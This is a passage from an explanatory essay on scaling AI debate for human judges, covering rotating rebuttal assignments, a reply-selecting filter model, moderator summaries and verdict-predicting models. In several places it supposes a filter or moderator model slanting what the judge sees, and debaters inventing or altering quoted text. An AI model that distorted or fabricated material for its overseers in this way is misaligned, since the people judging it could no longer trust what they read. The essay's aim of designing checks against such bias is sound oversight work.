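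Another option is to limit who answers whom. If each of six debaters replies to one assigned rival, a round has six rebuttals instead of 30. If the assignments rotate, everybody has answered everybody after five rounds, and each rebuttal can have a full 150 words. This also reduces free-riding, because Bob can't leave A to Carol when A is his assigned target. In a shorter debate, though, whoever makes the assignments decides which objections the judge never hears. If D's debater is the only one willing to mention the engineering report on the flood barrier, an organiser who favours the barrier would assign that debater to answer an argument about something else.

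When models debate to agree on an answer, letting each one read only some of the others' replies doesn't seem to do much harm. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran debates among four copies of a model on six sets of questions. For three of the four models they tested, ordinary debate did slightly better on average this way than when each copy read all the others' replies.

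Their own method chooses replies by their content. After each round, another model reads all the replies and the majority's answer, then picks the replies that disagree most with the majority and with one another. The debaters then read only those replies, in their original wording, along with the majority's answer and a measure of each debater's confidence.

When all the copies could otherwise read one another, debate with the filter beat a plain vote by an average of 1.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the model. The comparison favors debate because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds. They also tested only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The filter cut messages by 32% at best, but by only 6–8% with the smallest model and four copies. Debate with the filter took 3–14% longer than ordinary debate because the filter has to read everything first.

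The saving would be smaller on a panel with assigned positions, because the debaters all disagree and there are few duplicates to remove. The filter would also strongly influence which replies are read. Suppose five copies of a model support B and one supports D. If the filter passes on one reply for each, the readers see an even split, which is a form of false balance. The filter returns only the numbers of the replies it has chosen, so the department can at least record its choices and count how often it leaves out each position. The department should also show the judge how many debaters held each view.

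### Letting somebody else do the reading

A moderator could summarise the whole debate for the judge. Debatrix's notes on the championship debates were about a sixth as long as the speeches. At that ratio, the six-way debate would shrink from 2,700 words to 450, less than the judge of an ordinary two-sided debate has to read.

However, the moderator then controls the wording as well as the selection. The closest evidence of the harm this can do comes from a variation that Nguyen and colleagues tried, in which the filter had to reproduce the messages it selected instead of giving their numbers. With the smallest model, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 74.7% to 57.0%, which they attribute to inconsistent formatting and lost information. Larger models would probably copy text more reliably, but accurate copying doesn't make a summary fair, because a moderator can report everything C's debater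 said and still make it sound unimportant.

The department could let each debater correct the summary of its own case in about 25 words, and require the moderator to quote the main claim exactly. Judges should be able to open the full speech behind any line. Irving and colleagues similarly propose that when answers are too long to read, debaters reveal only the passages they are arguing about. This works only if the debaters can't invent or alter what they reveal.

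They also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. For the department, a model could read all 15 debates in an all-pairs contest and a person could read the close ones. This saves the most human time, but a bias in the model would affect every debate the person doesn't read. The human judge should therefore also read a few of those, chosen at random, without seeing the model's verdict.
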